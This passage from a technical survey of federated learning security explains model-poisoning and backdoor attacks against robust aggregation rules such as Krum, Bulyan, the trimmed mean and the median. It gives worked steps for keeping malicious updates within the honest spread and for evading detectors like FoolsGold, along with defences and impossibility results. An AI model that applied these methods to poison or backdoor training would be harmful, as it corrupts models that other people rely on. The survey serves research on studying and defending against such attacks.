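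The harm depends on how large the spread of honest updates is relative to their average. In the ten-participant example, the average is 0.10 and the standard deviation is about 0.026. Shifting down by 1.43 standard deviations gives 0.063, which still moves the model in the right direction. If the standard deviation were 0.2, shifting down by the same number of standard deviations would give −0.186 and reverse the step. Another NeurIPS reviewer thought the paper should have said more about this, since its main message is that honest updates may vary too much for robust statistics to work.

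### Why many small shifts add up

If an attacker shifts each of d coordinates by the same amount δ, the length of the whole shift is

√(δ² + δ² + … + δ²) = δ × √d

With a million parameters and a δ of 0.001, the length is 1, although no single entry changed by more than 0.001.

The noise in honest updates also adds up across coordinates. With a million coordinates, each with independent noise of standard deviation 0.001, an honest update lies at a distance of about 1 from the honest average. The squared distance between two honest updates is about 2. The squared distance between an honest update and a malicious one, placed z standard deviations from the honest average in every coordinate, is about 1 + z². If z is below 1, the malicious update is closer to the honest updates than they are to each other. Krum returns the update with the closest neighbours, so it tends to select the malicious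 one, especially if several colluders send identical copies.

Suppose the honest average has a length of 0.1, spread evenly over the million coordinates. Each coordinate is then 0.0001, so a shift of one standard deviation in the opposite direction turns it into −0.0009. Krum would return a vector that has the wrong sign in every coordinate, even though its distances to the other updates look typical.

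In *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) had earlier used the same variation between honest updates to hide a change concentrated in one coordinate. In the example, the attacker sends the honest average with a single entry changed by 1. Its squared distance to an honest update is again about 1 + 1 = 2, so a rule that checks only distances does not flag it. Yet that entry has moved by 1,000 standard deviations, the square root of the number of entries (a million). El Mhamdi and colleagues concluded that a proof of convergence is not enough, because training can converge to a useless model.

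### Bulyan

Their repair, Bulyan, combines Krum with a check on each coordinate:

1. The server runs Krum repeatedly, taking the chosen update out of the pool each time, until it has selected n − 2f updates.
2. For each parameter, it averages the n − 4f selected values that lie closest to their median.

Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 participants to tolerate f malicious ones. With 51 participants it tolerates 12, compared with 24 for Krum. It first selects 27 updates, then averages the three values closest to the median for each parameter. This stops the one-coordinate attack, because a value 1,000 standard deviations away won't be among those three.

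Small shifts in every coordinate can pass both of Bulyan's steps, and the first step can strengthen the attacker's position in the second. If Krum selects all 12 malicious updates, they make up 44% of the 27 that remain, up from 24% of the original 51. The formula for z gives about 1.1 for those 27 updates, compared with 0.36 for all 51 participants.

Baruch and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a small classifier that reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. A fifth of the participants were malicious and shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. The model lost 28% of its accuracy under plain averaging, 45% under the trimmed mean, 52% under Bulyan and 66% under Krum. With Krum, it lost a third of its accuracy even when only 5% of participants were malicious.

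Plain averaging did best because it diluted the shift with all the honest updates. It is still not a safe choice, because one colluder could send an enormous update in case the server averages, while the others keep sending the small shift.

The test used a shift of z = 1, but with about ten malicious participants among 51, the formula allows only about 0.28. The malicious values could do damage without becoming the median, so the formula is evidently a poor predictor of how large a shift an attacker can use. One of the NeurIPS reviewers also objected that the paper had not tested DRACO, a defence that has participants compute redundant gradients and does not rely on assumptions about the size of an attack.

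### Reversing the direction

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, started from what a training step needs in order to work. For a small step to lower the loss, the aggregated update A and the true gradient g must point in broadly the same direction:

g · A ≥ 0

Proofs for robust rules usually limit the distance between A and g rather than guarantee that g · A is positive. If g is 0.1 and the proof allows an error of 0.3, A can be −0.2, which makes g · A negative. Inner-product manipulation, named after another term for the dot product, is an attack that tries to produce this negative value.

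Against the median, malicious participants send large values with the opposite sign. Xie and colleagues give an example with honest values of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and malicious values of −4 and −2. The honest average is 0.1, but the median of all five is −0.1. They proved that if malicious participants are one short of a majority, they can reverse the expected median whenever every coordinate of the true gradient is small enough:

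|gⱼ| < σ / √(n − f − 1)

With 12 malicious participants out of 25, the limit is about 0.29 standard deviations. Training tends to reach this point eventually, because the true gradient shrinks while the noise remains.

Against Krum, the malicious participants need a small vector, so they all send the honest average multiplied by a small negative number. When 11 of 25 participants are malicious, Krum scores each update by its distances to its 12 nearest neighbours. A malicious update has ten identical copies at distance zero, so only two distances add to its score, whereas all 12 add to an honest update's score.

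Xie and colleagues tried both attacks on CIFAR-10 with 25 participants, starting at the 100th pass through the data. Twelve malicious participants (48%) broke the median, and 11 (44%) broke Krum. These are the largest numbers each rule is supposed to tolerate, so the results are weak evidence of what a small malicious share could do.

### Attacks fitted to a known rule

An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can run it on its own computer and adjust the malicious updates until they do the most harm. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, defined harm as follows. For each parameter, s is +1 if honest training would raise it in this round and −1 if honest training would lower it. The attacker tries to maximise

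s · (w − w′)

where w is the next shared model without the attack and w′ is the one with it. Each round then ends as far as possible in the wrong direction.

To attack Krum, the attacker shifts every parameter by the same amount in the direction opposite to s. The attacker starts with a large shift and halves it until a local copy of Krum selects the resulting update. The other colluders send nearly identical updates to make Krum more likely to select it.

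To bias the trimmed mean or the median, the attacker sends values just outside the honest range, on the side opposite to the honest change. Suppose 20 of 100 participants do this and the trimmed mean drops 20 values at each end. It removes all 20 malicious values, but also the 20 honest values at the other end. If honest values follow a bell curve, the average of the remaining 60, all of them honest, is still about 0.42 standard deviations away from the true average.

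The table shows error rates for a neural network trained on handwritten digits, with 20 malicious participants of 100.

| Rule | No attack | Attacker sees only its own participants | Attacker sees every update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 14% | 23% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 6% | 28% | 32% |

Krum did worst because when it selects a malicious update, that update becomes the entire step. Random noise from the malicious participants had almost no effect on any of the three rules.

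An attacker who doesn't know the rule can design the attack against a different one. Fang and colleagues found that such attacks still work to some extent against the actual rule, but Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), report that they have no noticeable effect. The two groups used different data, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr argue that Fang's attacks work well mainly on data made artificially uneven by the method Fang and colleagues used.

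### Min-Max and Min-Sum

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also designed two attacks for an attacker who doesn't know the rule. Both build the malicious update in the same way:

malicious update = honest average + γ × p

Here p is a fixed harmful direction, such as the opposite of the honest average, and γ is as large as a limit allows. The attacks differ only in the limit:

- **Min-Max:** the malicious update's distance from any honest update must not exceed the largest distance between two honest updates.
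- **Min-Sum:** the sum of its squared distances from all honest updates must not exceed the largest such sum for an honest update.

In the ten-participant example, the honest values are at most 0.08 apart. An attacker pushing downwards under Min-Max can go no lower than 0.14 − 0.08 = 0.06, which is the lowest honest value. Min-Sum happens to give the same limit here. With a million parameters and independent noise, both limits allow a shift roughly as long as the distance between an honest update and the honest average, or a z of about 1.

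They compared the attacks on CIFAR-10 with 50 participants, 20% of them malicious and unable to see the honest updates. The attack of Fang and colleagues lowered accuracy by 11.8 percentage points, and the shift by z standard deviations lowered it by 30.0. Their own attack lowered it by 44.5 points without knowledge of the aggregation rule, and a version fitted to the rule lowered it by 45.6, so hiding the rule from participants would have made little difference in this case.

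The direction of a malicious update can matter more. With Krum, pushing against the average of the honest updates reduced a model trained on shopping records to random guessing but made a digit classifier more accurate.

The server can also look for colluders whose updates all push the same way. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's own defence, divide-and-conquer (DnC), finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes those that lie furthest along it. For AlexNet, one of the two image classifiers they trained on CIFAR-10, the largest loss of accuracy with DnC was 6.1 points, compared with 36.8 under earlier rules. The attacks tested included one designed against DnC.

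In most of these experiments, the attacker controlled at least 20% of the participants, far more than Shejwalkar and colleagues later considered realistic for large phone apps.

### Backdoors inside the honest spread

An attacker who wants to ruin a model can push its weights in almost any harmful direction, and a larger push usually does more damage. An attacker planting a backdoor needs one particular change and wants to leave ordinary accuracy intact, so a small shift can be an advantage.

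For their backdoor, Baruch and colleagues trained a malicious model on pictures with a bright square in one corner, with a penalty for moving away from the average of the participants' models. They then moved any parameter that was still more than z standard deviations from the average back to that limit. With 12 malicious participants of 51 and a z of only 0.2, they got these results on CIFAR-10:

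| Rule | Attack success rate | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 7.3% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 80.7% | 55.6% |
| Krum | 95.1% | 52.5% |
| Bulyan | 84.3% | 51.9% |

Plain averaging again diluted the attack, but not in a test on handwritten digits with a z of 1. In that test, the backdoor worked every time and the model still classified 95.6% of ordinary digits correctly.

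Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, describe an attacker who starts with an enlarged backdoor update, as in model replacement. This update lies outside the spread of honest updates, and the attacker moves it towards their average until it meets the Min-Max limit. They report that the attack planted backdoors despite three newer defences, including FLAME. An attack meant only to lower accuracy, based on Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's method, failed against all three.

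A defence can also fail in just one of these respects. In *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) compared defences using 30 participants with uneven data. On pictures of clothes, DnC resisted inner-product manipulation and Min-Max fairly well as long as fewer than half the participants were malicious, but Neurotoxin, the backdoor attack that avoids busy coordinates, still succeeded. No existing defence withstood every attack they tried.

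### Getting selected by Krum

*Bypassing Krum* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) describes a backdoor attack in which the attacker knows that the server uses Krum but can't see any honest updates. The attacker trains several clean models on its own data, varying how it trains each one, and uses the results as stand-ins for honest updates. It trains the backdoor first and then moves the malicious update towards where the stand-ins lie closest together, since Krum is likely to choose an update from there.

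In the main test, on CIFAR-10, three of the ten participants in each round were malicious. Krum selected a malicious update in 29 of 100 rounds, compared with nine under an older attack. Random selection would have picked a malicious update in about 30 of the 100 rounds, so Krum did no better than chance at avoiding them. At the end of training, the backdoor worked on every triggered picture, and accuracy on ordinary pictures was 91.8%. The older attack ended with a success rate of 76% and an accuracy of 71.3%.

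Multi-Krum included 175 of the 300 malicious updates, up from 62, but this hardly changed the outcome because the older attack already had a success rate of 99.5%. The new attack also had a success rate of 97.7% against the trimmed mean, although Subramanian and colleagues had not designed it for that rule. All these results come from small models; the CIFAR-10 classifier has only about 270,000 parameters.

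### What the attacker has to know

All these attacks use some information about honest updates, but a participant normally sees only its own. Attackers therefore usually have the malicious participants train honestly first and treat the resulting updates as a sample of everyone's.

| Attack | What it uses | How the attacker can guess it |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by z standard deviations | The average and spread of each parameter | From the colluders' own honest updates |
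| Inner-product manipulation | The direction of the honest average | Xie and colleagues assume it is known |
| Fang and colleagues' attacks | The rule and all honest updates | Direction and range from the colluders' updates, with an assumed rule if necessary |
| Min-Max and Min-Sum | The honest average and the distances between honest updates | From the colluders' own honest updates |
| Subramanian and colleagues' attack | The rule and where honest updates lie closest together | From several clean models trained on the attacker's data |

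If 12 colluders have data that resemble everyone else's, their estimate of a parameter's average is typically off by σ/√12, or about 0.29 standard deviations. This error is small compared with a shift of 1 standard deviation but larger than the shift of 0.2 that Baruch and colleagues used for their backdoor. They say their attack needs only the colluders' data, but a NeurIPS reviewer complained that they had not specified whether the 12 malicious participants in their tests could see more. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr classify the attack as assuming full knowledge of honest updates.

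Guessing weakens some attacks more than others. It made almost no difference to Fang and colleagues' attack on Krum in the table of error rates. But when they trained a simpler classifier on the same digits, their attack on the trimmed mean raised the error rate from 12% to 52% with full knowledge and only to 23% without it. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's fitted attack on Krum lowered accuracy on digits by 33.9 points with full knowledge and by 24.1 points without it.

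A poor sample also weakens the newer backdoor. When Subramanian and colleagues gave the attacker one clean model to imitate instead of several, the average success rate over all rounds fell from 88% to 76%. They expect the attack to work less well when participants' data differ strongly, because the attacker's own data are then less representative of everyone else's. Such differences therefore let a malicious update deviate further without standing out, but they also make it harder for the attacker to estimate which deviations would look ordinary.

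Attackers can also use past versions of the shared model. *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control* (2023) describes an attack that estimates the next honest model from these versions, then makes that model inaccurate while changing it as little as possible. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* criticises the earlier attacks for coordinating malicious participants only within a round, so that malicious updates from different rounds may partly cancel out.

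## What a robustness guarantee covers and where it stops

Baruch and colleagues damaged models trained with the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan without contradicting the proofs behind those rules. The proofs show only that a rule's output stays within a limited distance of the average of the honest gradients. Current theory expresses how tight that limit is as a single number.

### The robustness coefficient

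Boudou and colleagues use the current definition. A rule that tolerates f malicious participants out of n is robust with coefficient κ (kappa) if

|R − ū|² ≤ κ × V

Here R is the rule's result, ū is the average of the honest updates, and V is the variance of the honest updates along the direction in which they vary most. The inequality must hold for any updates. It must also hold for every group of n − f participants, because the server doesn't know which participants are honest.

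In the ten-participant example, V is about 0.00067. The median differs from the honest average by 0.005, so its squared error is about 0.04 × V. The plain average differs by 0.9, so its squared error is more than 1,200 × V. An attacker can make that ratio arbitrarily large by sending a larger malicious update, so no fixed coefficient of V can bound the plain average's squared error. If the honest updates are identical, V is zero and a robust rule must return exactly that update.

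Allouah and colleagues proved in *Fixing by Mixing* that no rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f). With four malicious participants out of 20, the minimum is 4/12, or 1/3. To see why, suppose 16 participants send 0 and four send 1. If those four are malicious, the honest updates have zero variance, so the rule must return 0. But the malicious participants could be four of the 16 that sent 0. The honest updates are then twelve zeros and four ones, with an average of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875. The server has received the same numbers, so it returns 0 again. Its squared error is 0.0625, a third of the variance.

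| Malicious participants out of 20 | Lowest possible κ | Error this permits, in standard deviations along the most varied direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 2.12 |

Some well-known rules have coefficients far above the minimum when there are few attackers. Suppose 50 honest participants send −1, another 50 send +1, and one attacker sends +1. The average of the honest values is 0, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all return 1. An error this large means their coefficients are at least 1, while the minimum for one attacker among 101 participants is about 0.01. Nearest-neighbour mixing fixes this problem, and SMEA avoids it without mixing.

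*Fixing by Mixing* defined V as the total variance over all directions. The paper that introduced SMEA, by Allouah and colleagues, replaced this with the largest variance in any single direction. This makes the requirement stricter, but having few participants limits how much stricter. Sixteen honest updates can differ from their average in at most 15 independent directions, so the change reduces V by at most a factor of 15.

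### Errors that more training doesn't remove

The coefficient describes one round. For a whole training run in which honest participants send exact gradients of their own losses, Allouah and colleagues proved that the server can find a model where

|gradient|² ≤ 4κG² + 4L × (starting loss − lowest possible loss) / T

The gradient on the left is that of the honest participants' average loss. T is the number of steps, and L measures how quickly the gradient can change. G² measures heterogeneity as an upper limit on the average squared distance between the honest participants' gradients and their mean. Only the second term shrinks as training continues.

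Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that no algorithm can remove this error in general. Suppose the zeros and ones in the last example are the values of a parameter w that suit each participant best, and each participant's loss is half the squared distance between w and that value. The server should then find w = 0 or w = 0.25, depending on who is malicious. Any value it chooses will be at least 0.125 away from one of these answers, and further rounds would give it no new information.

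Karimireddy and colleagues turned this ambiguity into an attack called mimic, in which all the malicious participants copy the updates of one honest participant. No filter can separate the copies from the original by their content. With five malicious participants out of 25, models trained on handwritten digits reached these accuracies:

| Rule | Similar data | Uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.2% | 92.7% |
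| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% |
| Centred clipping (explained below) | 93.2% | 91.5% |

Bucketing, a remedy for uneven data, averages the updates in small random groups before applying the robust rule. With groups of two, accuracy on uneven data rose to 91.2% for the geometric median but only to 53.2% for Krum. Bucketing makes the inputs more alike, but one malicious update spoils its whole group, so groups of two can double the malicious share.

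An exception arises when a model is large enough to fit every honest participant's data at once, because all the honest gradients then shrink to zero at the same point. The honest updates differ less as training goes on, which leaves an attacker less variation to hide in. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can reach the optimum in this case, provided the malicious share is small enough given the remaining differences between participants.

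Heterogeneity can also lower the share of malicious participants that any algorithm can tolerate. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, pointed out that a fixed limit G² doesn't exist even for simple problems. If one participant's gradient is w and another's is always 0, the difference between them grows without limit as w grows. They therefore allowed the average squared distance to be as large as

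G² + B² × |average honest gradient|²

where B measures how fast disagreement grows with the gradient. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee a useful result unless the malicious share is below 1/(2 + B²). This is the familiar one half if B is zero, but a quarter if B² is 2 and a tenth if B² is 8. Below the threshold, the unavoidable error is proportional to

f / (n − (2 + B²)f) × G²

With four malicious participants out of 20, the fraction rises from 1/3 when B² is 0 to 1 when B² is 2. When B² reaches 3, the denominator is zero and the error has no limit.

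In an experiment consistent with this result, Allouah and colleagues gave each of ten honest participants handwritten digits of a single class and added between one and nine malicious participants. They combined mixing with Krum, the trimmed mean and both kinds of median. All four combinations failed to converge once more than a quarter of the participants were malicious. The threshold will often be higher in practice because data is rarely divided so extremely, but an operator can't easily measure B without knowing who is honest.

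Data heterogeneity matters in the same way when training has no central server. Ye, Sun and Ling (2025), in *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity*, linked it to the harm attackers do to a model's performance on unseen data. They found that this harm doesn't depend on how many examples each participant holds.

### Small biases and the need for memory

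Even if all honest participants draw their data from the same source, attackers can hide a small bias in the noise of honest gradients and repeat it every round. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) that a server can't fully correct such a bias if it ignores what each participant sent in earlier rounds.

Their proof compares two situations that look identical to such a server. The following version has 100 participants and one parameter w:

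- **Everyone is honest.** A participant's gradient is w − 20 with a probability of 5%, and w otherwise. The average gradient is w − 1, so the best value of w is 1.
- **Ten participants are malicious.** The honest gradient is always w, so the best value is 0. In each round, about five of the malicious participants send w − 20 and everyone else sends w.

In both situations, the server receives about five odd gradients and 95 ordinary ones in every round. A rule that looks only at the current round's gradients must treat the two cases alike, so it gets at least one of them wrong. A server that keeps records can tell them apart, because after 100 rounds with everyone honest, each participant has sent about five odd gradients, while with ten attackers, each attacker has sent about 50 and nobody else has sent any.

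The theorem covers the median, the trimmed mean, Krum, Bulyan and the geometric median. It says that their remaining error can be at least proportional to

malicious share × variance of the gradient noise / curvature of the loss

so the error may be small with large batches, and large where the loss is nearly flat.

Karimireddy and colleagues propose two changes. The first is momentum, in which each participant sends a running average of its gradients:

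new average = (1 − β) × new gradient + β × old average

Independent noise partly cancels in this average, but a bias that always points the same way does not. If β is 0.9 and the true gradient changes slowly, the standard deviation of the noise falls to about 23% of its original value. A constant bias of 0.3 standard deviations, which was easy to miss, becomes 1.3 standard deviations of the reduced noise. With β at 0.99, it becomes 4.2. Malicious participants can ignore the formula and send anything, but they have to hide among honest values that are much closer together.

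The second change is centred clipping, which limits each update's distance from a reference v, usually the previous round's result:

new v = v + average of (uᵢ − v) × min(1, τ / |uᵢ − v|)

Here uᵢ is what participant i sends and τ is the largest distance allowed from v. In the ten-participant example, let v be 0.09 and τ be 0.1. The honest updates are all within that distance, so the server changes only the malicious one, cutting it from 9.1 to 0.19. The result is 0.109, close to the honest average of 0.10.

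The advantage over ordinary clipping is clearer when honest updates are long but similar. If they are all near 10, ordinary clipping needs a length limit of about 10, so one attacker among ten can send −10 and lower the average to 8. With a reference near 10 and a τ of 0.1, the same attacker can move the result by only about 0.01.

In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 participants, momentum generally helped every rule. Centred clipping with momentum performed almost as well as training without attackers when five of the participants used the small-shift attack of Baruch and colleagues. The proven guarantee is much weaker than these results. It covers a malicious share of at most 10%, and it contains a constant of 4,000, which Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to reduce. The right τ also depends on how much honest updates vary, which the server has to estimate.

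Memory helps only if the attackers keep the same identities. If different participants can be malicious in each round, the impossibility result applies even to algorithms with memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance. That would work for a group of hospitals, but a phone that takes part once in thousands of rounds has no useful history. Momentum also doesn't reduce heterogeneity, because averaging a participant's gradients over time doesn't make its data more like anyone else's.

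### Close to the honest average, with a backdoor

The robustness coefficient limits the length of the error but not its direction. The limit is relative to how much honest updates vary in the direction where they vary most. An attacker can therefore place the entire permitted error in a direction where honest updates don't vary at all.

Suppose a model computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and classifies each input by whether the score is positive. x₂ is zero in all honest data, so honest participants never change w₂. Four of the 20 participants are malicious, and the server adds the aggregated update to the model. Eight honest participants send (0.07, 0) and eight send (0.13, 0), which makes V equal to 0.0009. Even with the lowest possible coefficient of 1/3, the aggregated update may be off by 0.017.

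The four attackers send (0.10, −0.03). SMEA selects the 16 updates with the smallest maximum variance, including all four malicious ones, because their w₁ values lie in the middle of the honest ones. The aggregated change in w₂ is 4 × (−0.03) / 16 = −0.0075. The total error is about 0.011, well within the limit.

If w₂ starts at zero and ordinary inputs of one class score about 1, an attacker who can set x₂ to 200 lowers that score by 1.5 after a single round, which reverses the classification. If x₂ can be only 1, the attacker needs 200 such rounds to lower the score as much. The change in w₂ doesn't affect the loss on honest data, so honest gradients never push it back, and training can converge exactly as the theorems guarantee and still leave a working backdoor.

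The coordinate-wise median would stop this attack, since 16 of the 20 values for w₂ are zero. Yet its coefficient is worse than SMEA's, so the coefficient is a poor guide to protection against backdoors. The median loses this advantage when honest values vary in every parameter, because the attacker can then hide a shift in each one. The attack on the embeddings of rare words is closer to this example, because most honest participants seldom change those parameters.

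Both papers by Karimireddy and colleagues leave backdoors out of their guarantees. *Learning from History* calls them "orthogonal" to the attacks it studies, and the bucketing paper focuses on overall accuracy. Their exception for very large models may help the attacker, who can use the spare capacity to plant a behaviour that nobody's data contradict. A guarantee against backdoors would have to limit how much the model's answers change on triggered inputs, as CRFL's certificates do for some kinds of altered training data.

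### The impossibility argument

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, argue that no developer can make a large model both highly accurate and secure. Their argument against robustness to malicious data has five premises:

1. **High accuracy requires vast amounts of unverified data from users.** English Wikipedia had about four billion words, while a billion people who each write 300 words a day produce about a million billion words in ten years.
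2. **It also requires enormous models** that memorise much of their training data.
3. **Honest users differ fundamentally.** People complete "the greatest tennis player of all time is" with different names, and more data from each of them won't settle the matter.
4. **Some users are malicious, and the developer can't tell which.** Facebook removed six billion fake accounts in 2019 alone.
5. **Secure training is at least as hard as estimating an average securely.** Training repeatedly averages vectors that come from users, and in the simplest learning problem the best model is itself an average.

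The conclusion follows from a short proof. Let N be the number of users, f the number of malicious ones, and Δ the maximum length of a user's vector. Suppose N − f users send the same vector of length Δ and the other f send its exact opposite. As in the example with zeros and ones, the server can't distinguish a malicious minority from an honest one. The honest averages in these two cases are 2fΔ/(N − f) apart, so any estimate is wrong by at least fΔ/(N − f) in one of them.

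El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect Δ to grow with the square root of the number of parameters, so it would be about a million for a model with a trillion parameters. If one user in a thousand is malicious, the error can be 1,000, or a million when squared. These numbers are large because Δ is large, and the error is only a thousandth of Δ. If the server clips all vectors to a length of 1, the same calculation gives an error of 0.001 relative to the average of the clipped vectors. A small relative error can still plant a backdoor if the attacker chooses its direction, but the size of the error alone doesn't show that an attacker can do this.

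A developer can reject the premise about unverified data if curated, checked sources are enough for the accuracy it needs. El-Mhamdi and colleagues thought too little certified data existed, but they also recommended certifying the people who provide data. Careful selection also weakens the premise about malicious users. Reducing their share from one in a thousand to one in a million makes the minimum error a thousand times smaller, though not zero.

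The developer can also remove much of the difference between machines' data by collecting the data in one place, shuffling it and giving each machine a random sample. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that training can be secure when most participants are honest and each has enough data from the same source. Although shuffling protects against a malicious machine, it does not protect against a malicious document already in the collection.

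The link between training and averaging rules out a method that secures every learning problem, because such a method would also have to estimate averages securely. But a developer needs security only for its own model and data, which may be easier to secure than the worst case. The reduction from training to averaging in *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* (2023) also depends on standard assumptions about convexity or smoothness, and the loss of a large neural network is not convex.

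Curating the data does little to weaken the premise about model size, since developers who curate also want large models. It also doesn't protect against whoever controls the training. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a proof that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a central server can plant a backdoor that no feasible number of queries would reveal. The operator of a phone keyboard trained by federated learning is in a weaker position than a developer with curated data, because it can't inspect or shuffle what users type.

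## Detecting malicious updates

A server that cannot see participants' data can still examine their updates, unless these are encrypted, and try to identify the malicious ones. Clipping and robust aggregation only limit an update's influence. If the trimmed mean drops a participant's values in one round, that participant still takes part in the next as before. Detection lets the server ignore, suspend or remove participants it judges to be malicious.

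*PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) matches the penalty to the strength of the evidence. The system is for hospitals that train a model together without a central server and record their updates in a shared log. It permanently removes a hospital only for misconduct that the log proves, such as resubmitting an exact copy of an earlier update. An update that merely looks unusual leads to a temporary suspension, because an honest hospital with unusual patients can produce one too, and expelling that hospital would permanently exclude its data from training.

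### False alarms

Suppose 10 of 1,000 participants are malicious, and a detector flags 90% of malicious participants and 5% of honest ones. It flags 9 attackers and about 50 honest participants (5% of 990), so only about 15% of those flagged are malicious. Even if the false alarm rate were 0.5%, about a third of those flagged would be honest.

The server could wait for more evidence and accuse only participants that the detector flags in at least four of ten rounds. It would then almost certainly catch all ten attackers and wrongly accuse about one honest participant. This calculation assumes that false alarms hit honest participants at random in each round, but a children's hospital among hospitals for adults may look unusual every time. In the worst case, the detector flags the same 50 honest participants in every round, and the server wrongly accuses all of them.

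### FoolsGold

When one person poses as many participants, the fake participants usually push towards the same goal, so their updates resemble one another. Krum favours updates with close neighbours, which helps such a group. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, took the opposite approach with FoolsGold, which treats close similarity as suspicious. It measures similarity by the angle between two vectors:

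cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The server then proceeds as follows:

1. It adds up everything each participant has sent so far, because single updates vary with the examples in the batch.
2. It calculates the similarity between every pair of these totals.
3. If a participant resembles another that has an even closer match elsewhere, the server reduces the similarity it counts against the first participant. Fung and colleagues call this pardoning.
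4. It gives each participant a weight of 1 minus its highest remaining similarity, rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, and pushes high weights towards 1 and low ones towards 0.

Suppose two fake participants have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and an honest one has a similarity of 0.6 to both. Pardoning lowers the honest participant's 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.6/0.95, or about 0.38. Its weight is then 0.62, compared with 0.05 for each fake. The last step raises the honest participant's weight to 1 and lowers the fakes' weights to 0.

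Fung and colleagues tested this with ten honest participants who each held pictures of a single digit. Without a defence, two fake participants who labelled 1s as 7s made the model misclassify 96% of 1s. FoolsGold stopped the same attack even with 990 fake participants. It did worst against a single attacker, because there were no other attackers with similar updates, so Fung and colleagues suggest combining it with Multi-Krum. In a test on network records, it also wrongly identified an honest participant as an attacker.

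An attacker who knows the method can disguise the similarity. If a is the malicious update and z is random noise, two fake participants can send a + z and a − z, which look different but still add up to 2a. The server can counter this by comparing only the parameters that matter most for the model's predictions. On the digits, this defeated the disguise once the server compared fewer than 10% of the parameters, but at 1% honest participants began to look fake too.

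Fake participants can also hold back their malicious updates until their past updates look sufficiently different. Under a very strict similarity limit, an attacker using this method needed at least ten fakes for every honest participant whose data opposed the attack. This protects the model only if fake identities are hard to create. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out that the number of comparisons is another limitation. It grows with the square of the number of participants, so a thousand participants form 499,500 pairs.

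### FLTrust

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server some data of its own. It collects a small clean dataset, of 100 examples in most of their tests, and trains on it in every round as a participant would. This produces a trusted update g₀. Each participant's update gᵢ then gets a score:

score = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀))

The server rescales every update to the length of g₀ and averages them, using the scores as weights. FLTrust therefore mainly limits each update's influence, although a score of zero effectively rejects it.

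Suppose the trusted update is (1, 0) and an honest participant sends (0.8, 0.6), which scores 0.8. An attacker who sends (−10, 0) scores zero, but one who sends (6, −8) scores 0.6, and the server shrinks that update to (0.6, −0.8). The average of the honest and malicious updates, weighted by score, is then (0.71, 0). This cancels the honest change to the second parameter, about which the trusted data gave no information.

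The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 100 participants, 20 of them malicious. Fang and colleagues tailored the attack in the middle column to the trimmed mean and the median.

| Rule | Error without an attack | Error under the fitted attack | Success of a scaled-up backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 16% | 81% | 100% |
| Krum | 54% | 51% | 7% |
| Trimmed mean | 24% | 72% | 96% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 25% | 75% | 96% |
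| FLTrust | 18% | 20% | 2% |

An attack designed specifically against FLTrust also raised its error to only 20%. FLTrust still benefited from the participants' data. On digits divided unevenly among them, its error was 5%, compared with 21% for a model trained only on the trusted examples.

Cao and colleagues proved a limit on the error that holds for any number of malicious participants, because the server no longer depends on an honest majority. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex and that the trusted examples and all participants' data come from the same source. If the trusted X-rays all come from adults, for example, FLTrust may give children's hospitals low scores. The permitted error grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of parameters to trusted examples. For a million parameters and 100 examples, that factor is 100, so the theorem guarantees little.

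### FLAME

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, combine detection with clipping and noise, so that each measure handles malicious updates that the others might miss:

1. The server groups the participants' models by direction and removes those that don't fit in. This targets participants who trained so heavily on the backdoor that their models point elsewhere.
2. It clips the remaining models, in case an attacker has scaled one up.
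3. It averages them and adds random noise to erase backdoors from models that looked ordinary enough to pass the first two steps.

Filtering and clipping reduce the amount of noise the server needs, and Nguyen and colleagues derived how much is enough. They assume that fewer than half the participants are malicious. The server doesn't fix the number of groups in advance. If it always formed two, an attacker could plant two different backdoors at once, and the models carrying one of them might well be grouped with the honest models.

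Nguyen and colleagues report that FLAME removed backdoors from image classifiers, word predictors and network intrusion detectors with almost no loss of accuracy. However, FLAME's filter almost always let through a later attack by Zhuang and colleagues, which targets backdoor-critical layers.

### FLDetector

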